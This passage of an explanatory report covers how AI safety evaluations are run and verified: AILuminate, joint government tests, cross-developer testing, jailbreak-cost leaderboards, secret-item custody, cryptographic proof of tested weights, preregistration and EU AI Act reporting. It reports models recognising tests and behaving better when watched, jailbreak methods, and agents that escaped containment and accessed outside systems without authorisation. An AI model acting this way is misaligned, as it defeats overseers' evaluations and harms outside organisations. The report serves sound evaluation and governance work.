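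C's score on the old suite is harder to estimate. It would be 2% if the six-point gap also applied there, since B originally scored 8%, but about 5% if C always fails two-thirds as often as B. The re-run shows the direction of the trend much more reliably than it puts both years on a single scale. Errors also build up over a series of such links, so after four links, each as uncertain as this one, the standard error of the total change would be about 4.5 points.

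All this requires the developer to have kept B's weights (the numbers that training produced), its settings and any filters that were part of the tested product. A re-run with improved filters would measure a product that did not exist in year one. The body could instead include some of the old secret items in the new suite and test C on them. That avoids the need for B, but each reuse gives those items another chance to leak.

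### AILuminate

The most developed safety suite of this kind is AILuminate, which tests how chatbots respond to requests for harmful content. The industry association MLCommons developed it with the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit that builds testing tools. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0.

Three contractors wrote the prompts, which cover 12 hazards, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, defamation, and medical or legal advice without a disclaimer. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per hazard, at random from the same pool. Developers can practice on one set, and the other is the secret official test. MLCommons also holds a reserve of prompts that can replace official ones. Some prompts openly ask for harmful help, and others use a simple pretext, such as a claim to be an AI-safety researcher. Each test consists of one prompt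 and one response, and none imitates an expert attacker who adapts to the model's replies.

A group of language models grades the responses. MLCommons keeps the details of this grader secret too, because a developer could use it to filter its model's answers and get a perfect score without making the model safe. The final grade depends mostly on how a system's failure rate compares with a reference. MLCommons sets the reference at the worse of the two best scores among systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights.

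| Grade | Rate of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

With 12,000 prompts, sampling error is small, and Ghosh and colleagues consider the grader's mistakes the largest source of error. They designed the grader to miss as few violations as possible, so it raises many false alarms. An Excellent grade allows 12 violations in 12,000 responses. If the grader wrongly flagged even 1% of safe responses, a flawless system would appear to have 120 violations.

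Ghosh and colleagues argue that the comparison with a reference greatly reduces this problem for the other grades, because the same false alarms also raise the reference's measured failure rate. But false alarms still make systems look more alike than they are. Suppose a system really fails 1% of the time and the reference 2%, which would earn the system a Very Good. If the grader also flags 2% of safe responses, the measured rates are about 3% and 4%, and the grade falls to Good.

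According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system received an Excellent on AILuminate 1.0. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models received Good or Very Good. MLCommons has since added a draft test with jailbreak prompts, and none of the 39 models tested did as well on it as on the ordinary test. MLCommons removed the vendors' names from those results, so buyers cannot use them to choose between developers.

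AILuminate grades are useful for comparing systems at one time but less useful for tracking progress. If the reference failure rate falls from 2% to 1%, an unchanged system that fails 2% of the time drops from Good to Fair. This keeps the standard in line with what is achievable. To show progress over several years, MLCommons would also have to publish failure rates for the same older systems on each new version. That should be feasible for the reference systems, since anyone can store a model with open weights. MLCommons requires companies that cite results from a withdrawn version to label them "obsolete".

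### Joint tests by governments

Government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have instead run three exercises in which several bodies tested the same models together. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

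The participants in the third exercise shared a test suite, but its items were not secret. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the institutes took most of the tasks from public datasets and that Kenya contributed ten new ones on fraud. Singapore ran two anonymised models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages to test whether an agent would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Native speakers and two other language models then graded what the agents did.

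The larger, closed-weight model passed about 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller open model about 23%. With 156 tasks and one run per language, a score near 46% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way, so small differences between languages could be due to chance. The pass rate also combined safety with ability. On some harmless tasks, an agent that could not operate its tools failed even if it had done nothing dangerous, and about 30% of harmless tasks in English ended in some execution failure. A more capable model could therefore have scored better on safety without being more careful.

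One grading model's verdicts differed from the human graders' on about 23% of tasks, and the other's on about 28%. Both models were more lenient than the human graders in most languages. If two institutes had used different automated graders, some of the difference between their results would have come from the graders.

The exercise also shows that scores from different suites are hard to compare without a link between the suites. The highest pass rates for any subset of tasks were 60–70%, compared with about 99% in the previous exercise, which used conversations instead of agents. Because the models, tasks and topics had all changed, the drop does not establish a trend. Seah and colleagues treat it only as a hint that agents pose greater safety challenges.

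A second strand, on hacking tasks, tested whether it is fair to use the same settings for every model. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one model became less accurate as testers raised the temperature, while the other barely changed. Using a single temperature for every model can therefore put one of them at a disadvantage. UK AISI recommends trying out settings for each model on a few tasks before the full test.

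The institutes aimed to improve testing methods, not to rank models. In 2026 the network turned to written guidance, and after a meeting in Seoul it planned further guidance on testing agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It has not yet produced a regular test suite with secret items that would let the public track developers from year to year.

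### Developers testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of four of its own models. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models to allow the tests.

Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 got perfect scores on one test of protecting a secret password. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, although in one scenario the gap with o3 disappeared once OpenAI allowed for errors by its automated grader. On a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's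 half of the exercise, no model seemed seriously misaligned and o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse.

OpenAI warned against treating the results as exact comparisons. For example, one of its tests gave Claude prompts that people had found by attacking particular OpenAI models. These prompts target known weaknesses of OpenAI's models but not of Claude, so Claude's good score may partly reflect where the prompts came from. A shared suite has the same problem if its writers keep only the items that one particular model fails.

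In the exchange, each company had its models checked by outsiders who know how models fail. But each was testing a competitor, and neither was committed to repeating the tests on later models. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two had come close to agreeing on a new round.

Testing by an independent body is easier to repeat across the industry. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, tested four developers' models under identical conditions. It measured the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding an attack that worked in every field tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude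 Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by its method would cost more than $14,000.

Gaps that large are unlikely to come from small differences in procedure, but the dollar figures still depend on FAR.AI's own attack software. If FAR.AI improves the software, the figures will fall even for unchanged models, and it will have to re-run the old models to show whether safeguards have improved.

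### FrontierMath and who holds the items

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, original mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI released in November 2024. It measures ability, not safety, but it led to the best-known dispute over access to secret test items. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, whereas earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the work. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. The following month, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally.

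Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise not to train on the items, but outsiders could not rule it out. When Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. That result doesn't show cheating, because the released model was a different version from the one announced, and Epoch used a different computing budget and selection of problems. Even a developer that keeps such a promise could use the items to choose the prompts or checkpoint that give the best score.

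Epoch later explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them. A model that has learned the other 250 should do worse on those 50, but comparing the scores is a weak check. For a model that scores about 25%, the difference between its scores on the two sets has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so only an inflation of about 13 points or more would be distinguishable from chance. OpenAI would also receive the questions for the 50 problems, so its staff could try to solve them.

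AILuminate allows a much more precise version of the same check. Its practice and official sets each have 12,000 prompts, so if a system fails 2% of the time, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is about 0.2 percentage points. A developer that had trained its model to handle only the practice prompts would be easy to catch, provided that the official prompts were still secret.

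A developer with early access to a safety suite could train its model to refuse the exact requests on the test, or to lose the specific knowledge that the items cover. The developer's promise not to do this is poor protection if it also funds and owns the test. The custodian should own the items, disclose who pays for them and give no developer early access.

AILuminate meets part of this standard. MLCommons owns the prompts and forbids its contractors to license them to anyone else, and Trask and colleagues note that it did not share them widely even within its own working groups. No single developer controls the benchmark, but the industry has considerable influence over it. Large companies have seats on the MLCommons board, employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia helped to develop the benchmark, and sponsors could choose to have their systems included in the first results.

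### Judging and protecting secret items

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the items' quality. A secret suite could contain ambiguous questions or wrong answers, and a developer with a bad score could not show that the test was at fault. Publishing a sample of the items partly solves this problem. Ghosh and colleagues published 1,200 of the 12,000 practice prompts, and MLCommons now describes all 12,000 as public. If a reviewer found that 3% of a random 1,200 were faulty, the rate among the secret prompts would probably be between 2% and 4%.

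Expert review can cover items that are too dangerous to publish, such as questions about weapons, but only if reviewers check enough of them. For AILuminate, 15 volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism across four languages, a small share of all the prompts. Reviewing prompts also doesn't reveal the faults of a secret grader. MLCommons could publish the grader's error rates for each hazard, measured on answers that people have marked, without revealing how the grader works.

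Leaks are harder to prevent. Testers usually reach a closed model through the developer's servers, so the developer receives every item as readable text. Contracts can forbid the developer from keeping the items. Google's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that such safeguards have long kept external testers' prompts confidential. Trask and colleagues, some of whom also work at Google, respond that items could still end up in later training by accident. It is safer to treat any item as exposed once it reaches a developer's servers and to use reserve items in the next round, but this requires a large reserve and makes every round more expensive. Google's pilot avoided the exposure by running AILuminate reserve prompts inside secure hardware that hid the prompts from Google and the model from the testers.

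The body has to link the suites within this schedule. If it runs B and C on the new items in the same week, neither developer has had time to train on them. If it waits a year to run B, the items may have leaked to C's developer, and an improved successor to C would no longer be a fair comparison.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also recognise that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the items. In the third government exercise, one agent completed a task that involved inventing a false identity, then advised using "such simulations responsibly". Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases in English for one model and five for the other, out of 156 tasks each. These counts are low, but the models were not especially capable. Apollo Research's difficulty with GPT-6 Astra, which often remarked that it was being tested, suggests that the problem is more serious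 for current models.

If a model can recognise when it is being tested, a comparison can make the less safe model look safer. In the worked example, B fails 18% of the 500 harder items and C fails 12%. Suppose B never recognises a test, while C recognises a third of the items and behaves well on all of those. C's 60 failures then come from the other 333 items, a rate of 18%, the same as B's. If C recognises more than a third, it is less safe than B whenever it believes the situation is real.

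Keeping items secret or rotating them does not stop a model from recognising a test, because a new item can look just as artificial as an old one. Seah and colleagues recommend making the tools and tasks more realistic, for instance by making a simulated website follow the real one's conventions. Testers can also read the model's written reasoning, report how often it mentions being tested, and give a separate failure rate for the items where it does not. This correction is incomplete, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. A comparison between two models is much less reliable if one mentions being tested far more often.

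### One suite as a target

Once buyers or regulators rely on a test suite, developers will try to score well on it, even if its items are secret. They know which hazards AILuminate covers and what the practice prompts look like, so they can improve in those areas. This is partly intended, because a model that refuses more requests for help with violent crime is safer in that respect. But it is harmful if developers neglect the hazards the suite leaves out. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only predefined, known risks.

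MLCommons forbids developers from tuning a system to raise its test score without making it correspondingly safer, and can exclude those that do. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because an outsider can seldom tell such tuning from ordinary safety training. Rotating the test items helps against memorisation but does not fix a narrow choice of subjects.

A fixed list of prompts also doesn't test how a model handles attackers who adapt. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval used software that revised its prompts in response to a model's answers. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. Methods that worked on one system were often less effective on another. A model's rank on fixed prompts may therefore be a poor predictor of its rank under determined attack.

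Using several suites from independent bodies is the best protection against developers tuning a model to the test, because they cannot easily tune it to every suite at once. AILuminate could test models on ordinary harmful requests, a test like FAR.AI's could cover deliberate attacks, and government institutes could hold the items on weapons. But a developer might advertise only its best score, so the bodies that run the suites should publish every result themselves and decide which models to test before they know the scores.

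## Proving that a reported score came from the named model

Keeping test items secret does not prove which model was tested. Testers who send the items to a developer's servers have to trust that the model that responds is the one the developer sells. Readers of a model report have the same problem, because one name can cover several versions.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The launch text, quoted in Willison's *llama 4*, attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version". LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to appeal to human voters (Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the released version to the leaderboard and changed its rules. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark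 rankings* reports that the released version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reproduces a post that put it in 32nd place.

The fall in o3's FrontierMath score after release is harder to interpret because, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out, the problem set may have changed as well as the model. If OpenAI and Epoch AI had each published a fingerprint of the model and problem set they used, outsiders could have confirmed whether one or both had changed. They would still have needed both versions of the model run on the same problems to know how much each change mattered.

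### Committing to a set of weights

A *hash* is a short string, often 64 characters, that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A developer that publishes the hash of the weights it tested cannot later pass off other weights as the same model.

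Publishing a hash is a simple form of what cryptographers call a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the general form as

com = Commit(*m*; *ρ*)

where *m* is the content, such as the weights, and *ρ* is a random number. A commitment has to be *binding*, so that nobody can open it to reveal different content, and *hiding*, so that it gives away nothing about the content. The random number provides the hiding. It matters most for short texts such as a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), because an outsider could otherwise hash likely prompts until one matched.

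In the paper's example, an insurance company passes an audit with a private model and then has to show customers that it still uses that model. In the paper's workflow, the company sees the audit data before it commits to a model, so it could train one to pass. An AI developer should therefore commit to its weights before it sees the test questions, if it sees them at all.

If the leaderboard entry had included a truthful hash of the tested model's weights, it would have exposed the mismatch immediately, because anyone can compute the hash of Maverick's released weights and compare the two. But a dishonest developer could publish the hash of one model and serve another, so proving which model earned a score also requires evidence that ties the hash to the test run.

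### Running the test in sealed hardware

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The chip can also sign a record of the software it has loaded, and outsiders can check the signature against the manufacturer's key. Engineers call this attestation too, although the signer is a chip rather than an independent body.

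Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use an enclave to run a secret test on secret weights:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. The enclave starts from publicly available software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a record of the software and the key.
3. The developer and the auditor check this record. The developer then sends its encrypted weights to the enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted code and questions. Neither can read the other's material.
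4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score.
5. The chip signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the weights, code and questions. The enclave posts the statement to a public log.
6. When the developer later serves the model from an enclave, the enclave compares the hash of the weights with the log and stops if they differ. Each user receives a signed statement with the answer.

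The last step would have revealed the Maverick substitution, but the signed score alone would not have, because it would have been a genuine score for the customized version.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Using ordinary processors instead of a GPU multiplied the cost by about 22, and the enclave itself roughly doubled it.

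Enclaves that include GPUs avoid most of this overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. In August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described systems that also encrypt the links between GPUs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had called scale the central limitation in April, because protection did not extend across several GPUs. Overhead is therefore no longer a good reason to avoid enclaves for a model that fits on one of these multi-GPU systems. Google's pilot with AILuminate prompts shows that a large developer can organize a test of this kind.

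The remaining weakness is that readers must trust the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues cite several successful attacks on enclaves, and anyone who extracts a chip's signing key could forge results. They suggest repeating the test on hardware from different manufacturers, so that readers can choose which signature to trust. However, each additional machine that holds the weights and questions increases the risk of a leak.

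### Proving the computation mathematically

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it, and it does not require trust in a chip. For a test with *N* questions *xᵢ* and correct answers *yᵢ*, the developer publishes a hash *h* and a score *s*, and proves that it knows weights *W* for which

H(*W*) = *h* and *s* = (number of questions where *f*(*xᵢ*, *W*) = *yᵢ*) / *N*

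Here H is the hash function and *f* is the model's computation.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) produced such proofs for a range of small models. Its software translates the model's computation into a long list of equations. The developer runs the test normally, then uses the recorded inputs and outputs to make a proof for each answer. The developer can publish all the proofs, which also reveals the answers, or combine them into one proof of the overall score. A user who later doubts that an answer came from the tested model can ask for a proof for that answer too.

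A reader can check the proof without repeating the computation because the software encodes the equations as polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a tiny fraction of points, so if the prover has cheated anywhere, a check at randomly chosen points will almost certainly fail. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that the chance of a false proof passing in its system is 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹.

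Making a proof takes far longer than checking it. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove a single token from a language model with 250,000 parameters, but only 2.69 seconds to check the proof. Newer systems handle far larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable. FlashProve's test model was Llama 4 Maverick.

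| System | Model | What one proof covers | Time to prove | Size of proof | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues' software | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | One token | 2,781 s | 0.7 MB | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion | One inference | 388 s | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s, averaged over a batch of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

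The times come from different hardware, and the proofs cover different things. By default, FlashProve checks only the one token that follows each 1,024-token passage, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. For a long written answer, it can optionally check every token, but against a looser criterion.

Solberg estimates the cost of a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. Proving a 500-question test with answers of that length would cost about $32 and take one GPU 13 hours. Proving answers to AILuminate's 12,000 prompts would cost about $770 and take 13 days, or less with more GPUs. These are small sums for a developer. Tests of agents could cost much more to prove, because they can run much longer than 16,384 tokens, the longest sequence Solberg timed, and the computation in the model's attention mechanism grows with the square of the length.

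Sable's other limitation is that each proof reveals a little information about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. A single run of AILuminate would require more than half that many. Sable therefore suits models with public weights, but an outsider with a suitable GPU could re-run the test on those models for much less than the proof costs. FlashProve is more relevant to closed models because it hides the weights, but *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that a proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary system needs to process the same text.

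### The served model and its stand-in

Sable and FlashProve both prove the output of a modified model. AI companies normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding makes the result depend on the order of the calculations. A proof needs exact steps, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version and the original differ in their most likely next token at 13.7% of positions in a standard text. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Sable's version scores 81.8% and the original scores 83.2%.

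A gap of 1.4 points might not matter for a general benchmark, but the gap could be larger on a test of refusals. A developer could remove this doubt by serving the whole-number version to customers. Solberg's software for doing so generates text at 79% of the speed of a common compressed version when handling 32 requests at once. Enclaves can run the original arithmetic, although Schnabl and colleagues had to compress their model to fit the prototype's memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model under slightly different settings.

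Song, an independent researcher, proposes checking random samples of the original floating-point computation instead. The default settings guarantee little for safety tests, because a developer could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every answer and still pass. Replacing a few sentences can turn dangerous instructions into a refusal. Lowering the limit on replaced tokens to a tenth would make proofs require about 6.6 times the resources. Even with a lighter security setting than the default, the prototype took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

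### Filters, prompts and the test itself

Even if the weights match exactly, users may not get the system that the developer tested. In OpenAI's tests of office work, a written policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes by more than half, yet the weights could have had the same hash with and without the policy. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different filters.

The commitment should therefore also cover the system prompt, filters, tools and sampling settings. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's confidential AI service already publishes a policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. Song's design includes hidden prompts in the commitment, but covers filters that run as separate models only if the developer commits to them too.

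A helpful-only version has different weights from the released model, so its dangerous-capability scores will never carry the released model's hash. Readers need evidence that one version came from the other. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave can sign a statement that it made a compressed model from a particular original, and they suggest extending this to fine-tuning. A developer could then show that it had produced both versions from the same checkpoint by stated procedures. It would still have to show that the procedure for the helpful-only version had not removed dangerous knowledge along with the refusals.

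None of these methods makes a bad test valid. South and colleagues concede that their proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". OpenAI misconfigured its HealthBench runs, and an enclave would still have signed the wrong scores. Grading can also fall outside the proof. If a second language model grades the answers, the developer has to prove that model's computation too, or run it in the same enclave. If human experts grade them, as in Anthropic's chemistry test, the technical evidence covers only the model's answers.

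### Registering the plan and logging every run

A developer could also run a test with twenty combinations of prompt and checkpoint, obtain a valid proof for each, and publish only the most favorable result. One remedy is to register the test plan in advance with a third party that records the date. The plan should identify the model by its hash, or give a rule for choosing it, and state the test, settings, number of runs and scoring rule. If the details are sensitive, the developer can publish a cryptographic commitment to the plan and reveal the plan after the test.

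STREAM encourages developers to register in advance how they will interpret results. For full credit on the criterion about what evidence would have changed the conclusion, McCaslin and colleagues require the report to state whether the developer registered its interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. But in March 2026, *Safety Under Scaffolding* called advance registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The paper also found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent effect of scaffolding on safety, so the freedom to choose a method after seeing the results is a serious problem.

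*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows how to register a test before the model exists. Its authors tested their method on 14 existing models, then registered the final protocol on 25 March 2026. They also registered a rule that only future mid-tier conversational models from four named companies would count, with stated exclusions. Grok 4.20 was the first to qualify and provided the main result, and the authors used five later models to check whether it persisted. They could not have chosen the protocol to suit those models' scores.

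Registering a test plan in advance offers weaker protection when developers test their own models, because they can try a checkpoint privately and register a plan only once they know the result. To prevent this, the developer could register before training ends, or an outside body could choose new questions after registration. Developers could also register several plans and later reveal only the one that worked. A registry can prevent this by publishing how many plans each developer has filed, including those the developer never reveals.

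A signed log addresses selective reporting more directly by recording every run. Each entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so deleting or changing one breaks the chain, and anyone with an earlier copy of the log can detect the change. The log should record the start of each run as well as the result. Otherwise a developer could see a test going badly and shut down the machine before it records a score. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave already publishes a signed record when it starts, which could serve this purpose if it also named the model and test.

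Such a log is complete only if the developer cannot run the test without logging it. The custodian of a secret suite can ensure this by releasing the questions only to enclaves that log every run. Readers could then see all twenty attempts and check whether the developer had published the most flattering one. If the developer holds the test, readers can confirm from the log that the recorded runs took place, but not that there were no others. Finding those would require someone, such as an auditor, with access to the company's computing records.

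## What the EU Code of Practice requires developers to report

Developers can choose whether to use templates, secret test suites and cryptographic proofs, but the European Commission can fine them for breaking the European Union's AI Act. A voluntary code of practice sets out how the most advanced developers can comply with the Act, and those that sign it promise to send the regulator a detailed report on each model.

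### From the AI Act to the Code

Article 53 of the Act applies to "providers", the companies that put a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many kinds of task) on the EU market. Providers must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They must also give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

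Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, which is the risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Neither article explains how to run a good evaluation or requires the provider to publish the results.

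The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the details in three chapters. Two cover Article 53, and the third, on safety and security, covers Article 55. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the third chapter, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other interested parties, and the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

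In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The safety chapter applies only to the few providers with the most advanced models, so it probably does not affect most of the smaller signatories yet.

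Signing the Code makes a company's dealings with the regulator more predictable, because the European Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act but must show in some other way that it meets them. Its documents may look quite different from a signatory's, so the AI Office cannot count on receiving the same kind of report from every developer. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

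### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 for models released after the rules took effect, and gains it on 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus changed other dates in the Act but did not delay the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028.

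The AI Office can now demand information, test models itself and order a provider to take specific measures. It can also restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give external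 evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission confirmed the requests in November in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the two companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach affected the EU, and what they had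 changed in their risk assessment as a result. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, contributed questions. No company appears to have been fined so far.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the two companies' tests. The reporting duty has the same gap, because the report on a model is due only when the developer places it on the market. A model used only internally may never have one. However, a signatory has to update the report on a released model if a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model undermines the case that the released model is safe. The AI Office could therefore learn of an unreleased model's escape through the report on a similar released model.

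### What the report has to contain

The Code calls the document the Safety and Security Model Report. The developer must give it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, and may redact only what national security law requires it to. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late. The developer must still send an interim version without delay, including its reasons for going ahead with the release.

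Every signatory has to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. This list is much broader than the scope of STREAM version 1.

*Description and specification (Measure 7.1).* The developer describes the model's architecture, abilities and tendencies, how it trained the model, and how it expects people to use it. It also lists the versions it offers or uses and how their risks and safeguards differ, so a reader could tell whether a score came from the product or another version. The developer must also specify how it wants the model to behave, including the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt.

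*Reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2).* The developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, explain how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision, and state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. That last requirement is a valuable addition, because none of the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded in 2025 explained what results would have overturned its conclusion. But each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. These are normally measurable risk tiers, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. Two companies' "highest tier reached" can therefore mean very different things.

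*Results and mitigations (Measure 7.3).* The developer must provide all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the risks. For each evaluation, it describes the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and compares the scores across model versions, across test settings and with human baselines where these exist. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from a fully elicited model, so the AI Office can see how much of the claimed safety depends on the safeguards. The report also describes each safety mitigation and its limitations, and how the developer expects to improve the model over the next six months.

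The words "all results" in Measure 7.3 matter for selective reporting. If a developer tries twenty combinations of prompt and checkpoint, a fair reading would require it to report the results of all twenty, since the spread of scores is clearly relevant to the risk. But the developer initially decides what is relevant. The AI Office can ask for more, because signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after release, but it would first have to suspect that the developer had left something out.

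*External reports and wider changes (Measures 7.4 and 7.5).* The developer includes any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, who keep control over publishing their findings. It also tells the AI Office about developments that could affect risk management in general, such as a new model whose written reasoning is harder for people to read.

*Updates (Measure 7.6).* The developer must update the report whenever it has reason to think the report's justification no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and tendencies are unchanged, the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or the model counts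 as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Each update includes a log of what changed and why.

### How much five samples can show

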